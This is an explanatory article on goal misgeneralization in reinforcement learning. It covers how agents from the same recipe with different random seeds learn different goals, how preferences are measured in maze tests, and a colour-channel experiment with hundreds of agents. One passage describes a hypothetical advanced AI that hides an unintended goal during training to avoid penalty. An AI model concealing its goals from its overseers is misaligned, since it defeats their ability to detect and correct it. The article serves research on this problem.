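# Measuring how learned goals vary between independently trained agents

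## Why one training recipe can produce agents with different goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training involves chance at many points, so training the same agent twice usually produces two different neural networks. The two agents often earn about the same reward on the training task, so the difference hardly matters there, but they can still behave differently elsewhere. In some experiments, agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training pursued different things once the situation changed. Measuring that variation means training many agents, testing each one in situations where the goals they might have learned call for different actions, and working out how much of the measured difference between them is real.

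### Agents, episodes and levels

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment (in a video game, the picture on the screen), picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which is often zero. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) defines a policy in the standard way, as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, either directly or through estimates of how good each action is. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Each episode of play begins in some starting state and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

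An agent that practises on a handful of game levels can simply memorize them. To prevent this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program uses random numbers to generate each level's walls, background pictures and object positions. In one game, Maze, the agent steers a mouse to a piece of cheese through mazes of 3 by 3 up to 25 by 25 cells. They found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels, and that closing the gap between performance on familiar and new levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels. An agent that does well on new levels has therefore learned something general about the game, but its success doesn't establish what it has learned.

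### The mouse and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made one change to Maze by always placing the cheese in the upper right corner during training. The agent learned to reach that corner in mazes it had never seen. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and still navigated competently to the upper right corner.

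They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. A mouse that got stuck against the walls of a new maze would instead show a failure of capability. The reward was not at fault either, since it came only from reaching the cheese. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when all the feedback it receives in training is correct.

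The intended goal here is to reach the cheese. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, one that earns similar reward in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. When the cheese is in the corner, an observer can't tell which goal the agent has learned. Finding out requires a distinguishing test, a situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely for game levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than a stated amount. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually produces a distinguishing level, but not if the cheese lies on the only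 route to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner then collects it on the way.

Here, "goal" is shorthand for behaviour in tests that distinguish between possible goals. The term doesn't imply that the network explicitly represents cheese or corners, and Shah and colleagues likewise define it without requiring an internal representation or a desire. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun, another Procgen game, supports this caution. They trained an agent with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally still ran to the end, so it could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. To test this, they made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest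 estimate to the spot just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction. Even a behavioural test only shows which of the goals being compared fits the agent's behaviour, and a goal nobody considered may fit just as well.

### What training reward leaves open

When the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks the cheese and an agent that seeks the corner earn the same reward in every training episode, so more training on such levels will not separate the two goals. This is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Similarly, x + y = 10 has many solutions, including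 x = 3, y = 7 and x = 5, y = 5, so the equation alone does not determine x.

Training can produce a proxy-chasing policy even when the proxy and the intended goal do not earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the two goals call for different behavior on a share α of the training levels, the distinguishing levels, and scale reward so that an episode earns between 0 and 1. A policy that always chases the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the perfect policy, only one within some margin ε of it, so it can produce the proxy-chasing policy if α is no larger than ε. This argument is the core of a theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In their corner maze, standard training kept producing misgeneralization until roughly 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a second game, where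 the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, about 1% was enough to prevent it, so the safe percentage evidently varies between games.

When the reward does not determine which goal an agent learns, Shah and colleagues suggest that the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some solutions more readily than others, and random effects such as the initial weights may do so. Inductive bias belongs to the training recipe, which is everything that stays fixed when someone repeats the training: the architecture, the algorithm, its settings (hyperparameters), the reward and the distribution of training environments. Random effects belong to a single run, which executes the recipe once and yields one agent. A strong enough bias will push every run towards the same goal, which may explain why Langosco and colleagues report consistent misgeneralization across several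 random seeds. With a weaker bias the goal can vary between runs, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found in a large population of maze agents that changing only the seed could change which of two objects an agent preferred.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong feature. Their example of structural failure is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Identically trained models should share a structural failure, whereas underspecification shows up as disagreement between them. If runs with equal training reward disagree, training did not determine which feature they learned. But agreement alone does not show that the data determined it, because the inductive bias may have done so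 instead.

The same ambiguity could matter much more outside a maze. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine two advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that pursues a different goal but understands that it would be penalized for revealing it, so both would behave identically throughout training.

### What a seed controls

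A computer gets its random numbers from a generator, an algorithm whose entire output follows from a starting number called the seed. Run the generator again with the same seed and the same "random" numbers come out. In a reinforcement learning run they typically feed into:

- the initial weights of the network, so that two agents differ before either has seen a level;
- the levels that the agent meets, and any chance events inside them;
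- the actions it tries, since a training agent picks its actions partly at random in order to explore;
- the order of experience, because many algorithms update the network on small random batches of recorded steps.

(Procgen levels have seeds of their own, which is a possible source of confusion. A level's seed fixes its layout, its look and the starting positions, as *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. The seed of the run influences which levels come up.)

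What the random seed affects depends on the training recipe. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a robot arm that learns by imitation, two of the control policies start from pretrained weights, so the seed affects only their sampling order and noise. For another policy, the seed also sets the initial weights.

Reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to such details because the agent produces its own training data. A classifier trains on the same photographs whatever it currently predicts, but an agent that happens to turn left early in a maze gets different data from one that turns right. Its next weight update is therefore different, and so are its later choices and the data they produce. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. In the worst case, according to *Let's Play Again* (2019), unlucky initial weights or early actions leave an agent permanently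 stuck with a mediocre policy. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the two main sources of variation, initialization and experience, to nature and nurture. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one source while holding the others fixed.

A seed does not fully determine the result of a training run. Many calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) are nondeterministic by default, and Nagarajan and colleagues warn that even a fully deterministic program may give different results on a different GPU or with a different version of a software library. This is a small problem for someone measuring variation across a population, because it adds one more source of difference between runs. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to recreate a single strange agent from its seed.

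### A recipe as a distribution over agents

This suggests treating a recipe as defining a population of agents, which includes every agent it would produce over all seeds. The agents actually trained are a sample from that population. Patterson and colleagues liken an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of laboratory rat whose members are generally docile, though an ornery one occasionally turns up.

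An average can describe such a population badly. When Patterson and colleagues used DQN, a widely used algorithm, to train 1,000 agents on a toy driving task called Mountain Car, the most likely final score was about −450, while some agents reached about −250. The mean, around −425, matched neither group. A single run can mislead even more. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with the same reward objective in which the behavioural effect under study was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only the second run would have got the sign wrong.

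For goals, the quantity of interest is how often an agent goes for the proxy. Number the agents i = 1, 2, …, n and give each of them m distinguishing test episodes. Write θ_i for the probability that agent i goes for the proxy in an episode drawn at random from the tests. This is the agent's true preference score. Nobody observes it directly. If the agent goes for the proxy in x_i of its m episodes, the fraction x_i/m is an estimate of θ_i. Over the whole population the scores have a mean and a variance:

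μ = E[θ_i]  and  σ² = E[(θ_i − μ)²],

where E stands for the average over all the agents that the recipe could produce. (The letter θ has other uses in this literature. Shah and colleagues use it for the parameters of a network and Abdel Sadek and colleagues for a level.)

Suppose one of n agents goes for the corner in 37 of its m = 50 episodes, giving an estimate of 0.74. Another 50 episodes might give 33 or 40. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* similarly found that a trained robot policy's score changes when it is tested again. Raising m reduces this variation, but even a million episodes with one agent would not show how agents trained from other seeds behave. Learning that requires a larger n.

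### How often, how many, how far apart

Suppose somebody trains a batch of agents on the corner maze and reports that they went for the corner in 30% of distinguishing test episodes. That sounds informative. It is an estimate of μ, and very different populations share the same μ. Here are three invented ones:

| Recipe | Preference scores in the population | μ | Share of agents with θ_i of at least 0.5 | σ² |
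|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every agent scores 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 30% of agents score 1, the rest score 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.21 |
| C | scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 | 0.3 | about 17% | 0.03 |

μ measures how often agents choose the proxy across all episodes. The adoption rate is the share of agents that count as having the proxy goal under a stated threshold (0.5 in the table). The between-agent variance, σ², measures how much the agents differ from one another. For a given μ, it can be at most μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 here, and it reaches that maximum only when every agent scores either 0 or 1, as in recipe B.

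These differences matter when choosing an agent to use. Under recipe A, careful tests of one agent reveal the preference score of all of them, and retraining with a new seed does not help because the next agent will be just as unreliable. Under recipe B, a new seed may well fix the problem, but a clean result for one agent does not show that the next will be reliable. Recipe C lies in between, and its adoption rate depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the rate from about 17% to about 58%, although no agent's behaviour changes. Under recipe A, the same change raises the rate from 0% to 100%.

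## Testing which goal a single agent has learned

A behavioural test estimates an agent's preference score θ_i. The tester puts two candidate goals in the same level, lets the agent play and records which one it reaches first. The resulting count can be hard to interpret, because an agent may reach one goal first by accident or without seeing the other, and even an agent that wanders at random gets a score.

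### Counting first contacts

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a second version of their maze. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed position. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the old target's colour and its shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. If the designer wanted an agent that collects lines, the gem is the proxy and the estimated preference score is 0.89.

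Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified this maze so that they could test many agents automatically. Their procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Train the agent to reach the yellow line until its performance has settled.
2. Generate 1,000 levels that it has never seen and put both test objects at random positions in each.
3. Play one episode per level, ending it when the agent touches either object or runs out of time.
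4. Divide the number of episodes in which it touched the proxy first by the number of episodes.

Every agent faces the same 1,000 levels, so no agent gets a higher score by drawing an easier set. The simplified mazes have 5 by 5 cells and no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other, and the tester doesn't have to exclude forced crossings.

Scoring requires a rule for episodes that time out before the agent reaches either object. Suppose an agent reaches the proxy in 45 of 100 episodes, the intended object in 15, and neither in the other 40. Its score is 0.45 over all episodes but 0.75 over those in which it reached an object. An agent that reaches the proxy in 45 episodes and the intended object in 55 would also score 0.45 over all episodes, so a score means little without the number of timeouts.

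Some goals can't be tested with a choice between two objects. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, an agent collects keys and earns its reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. This wasted effort is the evidence for a proxy goal, and recording which object the agent touched first would have missed it.

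### Accidental contact

An agent heading for one of two objects may run into the other by accident. To estimate a baseline for how often this happens, a tester can make an object invisible and count how often the agent still hits it. Langosco and colleagues did this with the coin in CoinRun. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than the baseline predicts, which suggests that the coin still had some influence on them.

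Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed a yellow line and an invisible object in the simplified maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of episodes, so they treated a score of 80% as full preference.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for scores in between. Suppose an agent heads for the proxy in a share p of episodes and for the other object in the rest, and that it hits the wrong object first with probability b in either case. Its score s is then

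s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b,  so  p = (s − b)/(1 − 2b).

With b = 0.2, a score of 0.65 corresponds to p = 0.75, and a score of 0.8 to p = 1. Setting the threshold at a raw score of 0.9 in this maze would therefore give an adoption rate near zero for the proxy goal, however consistently the agents pursued it.

The correction is based on an invisible object, which neither attracts nor repels, so it can't account for an agent that avoids a visible one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a red line on a black background. Some of these agents scored above 80% for that line when the alternative was a blue or green one, and the formula would put their p above 1, which is impossible. They suspect that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because the agents took it for a wall. The 20% figure also applies only to one small maze, so a different layout would need its own measurement.

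### Checking that the agent is still competent

A score near 0.5 can come from a competent agent that has no preference between the objects, or from one that stumbles around until it hits something. In the simplified maze, even an agent that moves at random usually finds an object before time runs out, so its results still look like a complete set of choices.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked capability by measuring the mean length of the test episodes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random agent took about 96. They plotted each agent's preference against its episode length, which separates agents that reach objects quickly but have no preference from agents that can't find their way. The check has to use the test levels because new objects can themselves disrupt an agent's behaviour. Some of their agents navigated well until they were tested with a blue line.

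The mean episode length can be misleading, however. Suppose an agent needs 4 steps in 60% of the levels and gets stuck in the other 40% until the limit of 500 steps. Its mean episode length is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 500, or about 202 steps, twice that of random movement, although the agent is fully competent in most levels. Its median is 4, which doesn't reflect the levels where it got stuck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe this pattern, with a mean of 200 and a median of 4, and report that it rarely occurred in practice. Reporting the share of timeouts as well as the median would reveal it. The agent's measured preference is also based only on the levels where it didn't get stuck, which may not be typical.

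Short episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible, some agents still averaged only 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers don't know what these agents were doing. Evidently, an agent that searches a maze efficiently could do fairly well on the capability check without steering towards either object.

### When the agent cannot see the choice

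The people who design a test usually see a sharper picture than the agent does. In the original maze, the software shrinks a 512 by 512 pixel image to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 cells, each cell is then two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can fall between the pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, in 100 random levels, the line was completely invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

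The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, which alone could produce an apparent preference for the gem. Consider an agent with no preference, which goes to the visible object when it sees only one and otherwise reaches either first with equal probability. Levels that show only the gem outnumber levels that show only the line by 30 percentage points, so this agent reaches the gem first in 50% + 30%/2 = 65% of episodes. The observed rate is 89%, so on these simple assumptions the difference in visibility explains some of the result but not all of it.

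The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also point out that training on a target that keeps vanishing from view may teach an agent a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as to head for the line. They drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes in which both shapes stay visible. The first agent they trained under these conditions still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. An agent can therefore learn a real preference for the gem, but the original 89% does not reliably measure how strong that preference is.

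### From one pair to 276

A choice between a yellow gem and a red line confounds colour with shape, and it doesn't show how the agent would treat a blue ring. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells to reach one object, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent on pairs drawn from 24 objects (four colours times six shapes). One of the colours and two of the shapes were never used for training targets. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, 27,600 in total. For every pair, Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

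So many results are only useful if they fit together. Brown and Young tried to summarize each agent by giving every object a single score, such that

P(A over B) = logistic(score A − score B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

An agent is equally likely to pick either of two objects with equal scores, and the larger the gap, the more often it picks the object with the higher score. They fit the scores with the Elo method from chess ratings, which uses the same curve in different units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They treat reaching no object as one more competitor and set its score to zero.

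Suppose that in 100 episodes an agent reaches object A first 60 times, object B first 30 times and neither 10 times. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, 6 to 1 for A over nothing and 3 to 1 for B over nothing. Each object's score is the natural logarithm of its odds over nothing, so A gets ln 6 = 1.79 and B gets ln 3 = 1.10 (311 and 191 Elo points). The formula then gives P(A over B) = logistic(0.69) = 0.67, which only restates the data. But if other pairs give a third object, C, a score of 0.41, the formula also predicts that the agent will pick A over C with probability logistic(1.38) = 0.80, even if it has never faced that choice.

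No set of scores can reproduce an agent's choices if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Training without distractors doesn't rule out such preferences, because it shows the agent only one object at a time. To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. Averaged over nearly 300 agents, the scores correctly predicted the object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

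This figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. Including those near-ties would lower it. The figure also covers only the direction of each preference. The predicted probabilities missed the observed ones by about 9 percentage points on average, though some of that is noise, since a rate measured over 100 episodes easily varies by several points. Accidental contact would add to the error. If the simplified maze's 20% baseline applied here, the observed odds could not exceed 4 to 1 for any pair, yet the formula would combine two such preferences into a prediction of 16 to 1. This would distort the sizes of the gaps between objects without changing their order.

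Brown and Young measured each agent's preferences for colour and shape separately by averaging its object scores over all the red objects, all the crosses and so on. An agent trained to reach a red cross valued crosses much more than red objects, whereas one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. They trained each sequence of targets with a single seed, so differences between two individual agents may be partly due to chance.

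### Goal-directed or merely reactive

All these scores assume that the agent is pursuing something. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a test of that assumption, which compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device, in their terms, reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An agent, in a narrower sense of the word than usual, picks actions that serve a goal. Given a trajectory τ, the full record of what the system observed and did, they calculate how probable it is under each description. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

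P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Their test world is a small grid with four coloured balloons. For p_dev, they average over rules that choose a move based on the type of cell ahead and the previous move. There are more than 10^14 such rules even without any randomness. For p_agt, they take each balloon in turn as the goal and work out the best moves towards it from every cell. They assume that the system makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They then average over the four goals and over all values of ε, so that a system that often makes mistakes still counts as an agent.

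When the system ran straight to the magenta balloon, −ln p was 11.31 for the agent description and 18.16 for the device description. A lower number means a more probable trajectory, so the agent description was about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable. Running in circles for 25 steps gave the opposite result, with 37.48 for the agent and 18.01 for the device. A detour of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as goal-directed.

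The result depends on which goals the calculation allows. In one trajectory, the system headed towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. With a single fixed goal per trajectory, the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change partway through, the agent description's score fell to 30.30, clearly better than the device description's.

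Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent description. They tried the definition on paths they scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The definition gave the expected results on these paths, but it has not been used to classify a trained network.

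The calculation is difficult to scale up because it requires a list of every goal the agent might have, a prior probability for each, and the best action for each goal in every situation. On the grid, the list is the accessible cells plus the goal itself, wherever it lies. In a video game that the agent sees as pixels, nobody can write down such a list, let alone solve the game for each entry. Langosco and colleagues mention the alternative of training agents on each candidate reward and seeing how they behave, but this is also intractable. They concede that their definition is of limited practical use for these reasons.

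Later measures avoid some of these problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of sampling policies, one more goal-directed than the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a hypothesized goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. This method can search a family of possible goals by gradient descent, but MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on a small grid and warn that larger problems may be intractable.

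Their measure has another drawback for comparing agents from different seeds. Two almost identical policies that differ in their first move can get very different scores, because they then spend the episode in different parts of the environment. A preference score over many random starting positions is less sensitive to such small differences.

### Goals that coincide in every test

Even a careful test can distinguish only goals that lead to different behaviour in that test. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the agent receives the picture as separate red, green and blue channels. In the original test, an agent that has learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel goes for the yellow gem, because a red line hardly shows up in that channel. An agent that has learned to pursue yellow objects also goes for the gem. Running a thousand more levels with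 the same two objects would make the score more precise but would not distinguish the two agents.

A green line can distinguish an agent that wants yellow from one that relies on the green channel. The agent that wants yellow should still choose the gem, but the line and the gem are equally bright in the green channel, so shape can decide the other agent's choice. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents with a green line, many chose the line. They proposed the colour-channel explanation afterwards, when they asked why a new colour had made agents favour the shape.

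The true reward may not be the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues gave an agent on a small grid the same reward for reaching any of several neighbouring cells, and calculated the best policy. That policy heads for the nearest of those cells, so a goal that included only the nearest ones predicted the agent's moves better than the actual reward did. Further tests could distinguish the two goals, for instance by blocking the nearest cells and checking whether the agent heads for the others.

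Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might reveal which features of the environment an agent responds to, without researchers having to test every alternative, but they considered the field too young to replace behavioural tests. The CoinRun critic's misleading value estimates are also a reason for caution about this approach.

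## An experiment with hundreds of maze agents

Theory doesn't settle how often a training recipe produces each goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose to leave inductive bias out of their theorem, which covers only whether goal misgeneralization is possible. Measuring how often each goal appears requires training many agents, which takes a lot of compute. In the original maze, a single training run took about 40 hours of GPU time, so a hundred runs would have taken one GPU more than five months. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simplified maze for their preference tests that cut a run to about 40 minutes, mainly because an agent needs much less experience to master it. At that speed, a hundred runs take less than three days. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes, and their results are probably the most direct evidence so far of how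 a learned goal varies between runs.

### One recipe, a hundred seeds

Each agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its target and nothing for anything else. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy is a convolutional network, which scans the picture of the maze with small learned filters. It has no memory of earlier steps.

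In the main experiment, the target was a yellow line on a textured background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, so that all of them would converge, and changed only the random seed between runs. The seed set the initial weights and the training levels. Every agent then faced the same 1,000 test levels. They repeated the procedure with other targets and backgrounds:

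| Target in training | Background | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| yellow line | textured | 100 |
| yellow line | black | 100 |
| yellow line | grey | 100 |
| red line | black | 100 |
| red line | grey | 100 |
| white line | black | 512 |

Each row is a separate recipe, and the group of 512 served mainly as a search for rare behaviour.

### Three tests of the same agents

When the 100 agents trained on textured backgrounds had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem and reached it efficiently, as Langosco and colleagues had found. Several others were just as competent but had no preference.

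Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained competent. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

The agents weren't retrained between these tests, so their networks already differed when they faced the red line. Much of that difference didn't show up in the red-line test. The between-agent variance σ² therefore depends on the test as well as the recipe, and a low value in one test doesn't show that all the runs learned the same thing.

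This may also be why Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across seeds in a very similar task. If 90% of the agents a recipe produces strongly prefer the gem to the red line, a few agents tested only with a red line would probably all prefer the gem. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.73 for three agents and still 0.35 for ten.

The 90% figure is invented because Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't give counts. They published scatter plots with one dot per agent and described the results in words such as "most", "many" and "several". The plots show that preferences differ, but the paper doesn't report an adoption rate, a value of σ², or a test of whether the scores form two separate groups.

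### How a yellow line looks to an agent

The agent receives each colour channel as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255. In the simplified maze, which uses pure colours, yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel. During training, an agent can detect the yellow line through any of the three channels, because even the lack of blue can stand out against a textured background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that the choice of channel is arbitrary and varies between runs, which would make agents react differently to new colours.

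The consequences are easiest to work out on a black background, which is 0 in every channel. An object is then invisible in any channel where its own value is 0:

| Test | What an agent relying on the red channel sees | What an agent relying on the green channel sees |
|---|---|---|
| red line or yellow gem | both | only the gem |
| green line or yellow gem | only the gem | both |
| red line or green line | only the red line | only the green line |
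| blue line or yellow gem | only the gem | only the gem |

An agent that sees only one object should head for it. If it sees both a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that only sought brightness in the green channel would choose each about equally often, because both are bright in that channel. But many agents preferred the green line, so they must have learned something about shape as well.

The channel explanation does not by itself account for the results with the red line. Yellow contains as much red as green, so some agents should rely on the red channel and prefer a red line to the gem, just as others preferred a green line. But in the test on textured backgrounds, most agents preferred the gem, and the exceptions that Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe had no preference. The researchers suspected that the textures caused this result. The textures' colours are unevenly distributed across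 the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another.

### Taking away the textures

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and tested each on 14 pairs of objects. The results for the red line against the gem and the green line against the gem now looked much more alike, which supports their suspicion. But the background changed in both training and testing, so it isn't clear how the textures caused the imbalance. The textures could have steered agents towards one channel during training or hidden some of the objects during the tests. Testing the texture-trained agents on black backgrounds would help distinguish these possibilities.

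A choice between a red line and a green line tests the channel hypothesis more cleanly, because the two objects have the same shape. The agents split roughly evenly between the two lines, as expected if the choice of channel were arbitrary. Many had only a weak preference, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret as a sign that these agents had learned to use both channels.

A weak preference can also have other causes. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and they suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. Similarly, a maze agent might reliably go for the red line in some levels and the green line in others, and still score about 0.5 overall. It might also go to whichever line is nearer. Replaying each level several times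 would show whether the choice depends on the level, and moving the lines would show whether distance explains it.

Agents that preferred the red line lost some competence in this test, but those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the colours of the walls, or perhaps of the mouse, may be responsible.

The hypothesis also implies that an agent's results in different tests should be related. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it should choose a green line over a red one and also a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared the 100 agents' scores in these two tests with a linear regression. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. They considered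 this relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

Chance in the test episodes can explain only a little of the remaining 44%. A score based on 1,000 episodes has a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and the agents differed by far more than that. Part of this remainder is compatible with the hypothesis. An agent that relies on the red channel sees both the gem and the red line, so its choice depends on how much it has learned about shape, which could vary between agents that use the same channel. Accidental contact also keeps scores near 80% even when preferences are strong, which can make an otherwise linear relationship nonlinear.

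The figure of 0.56 might also overstate the support for the hypothesis, because both tests include a red line. An agent that avoided red lines for any reason, perhaps because it took them for walls, would score high in both. Comparing two tests with no object in common would be more convincing. For example, a choice between a cyan line (green and blue) and a purple line (red and blue) could replace the choice between green and red.

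Agent-8894, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek named after its seed, clearly doesn't fit in this group. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Its preference for green over red suggests that it relied on the green channel, but the red line is invisible in that channel, so the agent should have preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent prefers green but cares even more about the shape of a line. If so, it must also be able to see a red line, so it was not using the green channel alone.

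### Agents with only one channel to choose

If agents differ because they rely on different channels, then leaving them only one useful channel should make them agree. A pure red line on a black background is visible only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach such a line and expected no goal misgeneralization. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen the line by its shape. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two objects. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

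The agents may also have learned from the channels in which the target was missing. The network receives the green and blue channels too, and a red line is bright in red and dark in green. An agent that had learned both features might reject a yellow line, which is also bright in green, and go for the red gem, while one that had learned to ignore green might go for the yellow line because of its shape. This is a guess, but other results from the same group suggest that its agents did react to green and blue. Some seemed to avoid green and blue lines. Another, Agent-1983, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one, although neither appears in the red channel.

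Agents from different runs may therefore differ in more than which single channel they rely on. They could also differ in how they respond to light and dark in each channel, and in how much shape affects their behavior. The split between the red and green channels among agents trained on yellow lines would then be one part of a more complicated pattern.

Every coloured line stands out from a grey background in all three channels, as either a lighter or a darker stripe. With grey backgrounds, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared again, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, which is further evidence that the textures had caused it. But the agents also lost much more competence, which makes their preferences harder to interpret.

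In the paper's abstract, the researchers attribute the agents' behaviour to the arbitrary choice of a colour channel. In the conclusion, they attribute only part of it to the way computers encode colour, and the evidence fits this weaker claim better. Whichever claim is right, the seed can change an agent's preference, because agents with the same recipe and similar competence chose different objects on the same test levels.

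### How far the result extends

These mazes are hard to generalize from because their colours are pure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real images rarely contain colours that are completely absent from one or two channels, so ignoring a channel may matter less there. They also acknowledge that their maze may not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a real preference between colour and shape. Every group used the same algorithm and network design, so the experiment doesn't show whether other designs would vary more or less.

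The experiment also does not show what in a run causes the variation, because a new seed changed both the initial weights and the training levels. An agent might come to rely on green because of the filters it started with, or because green happened to be more useful in its early mazes.

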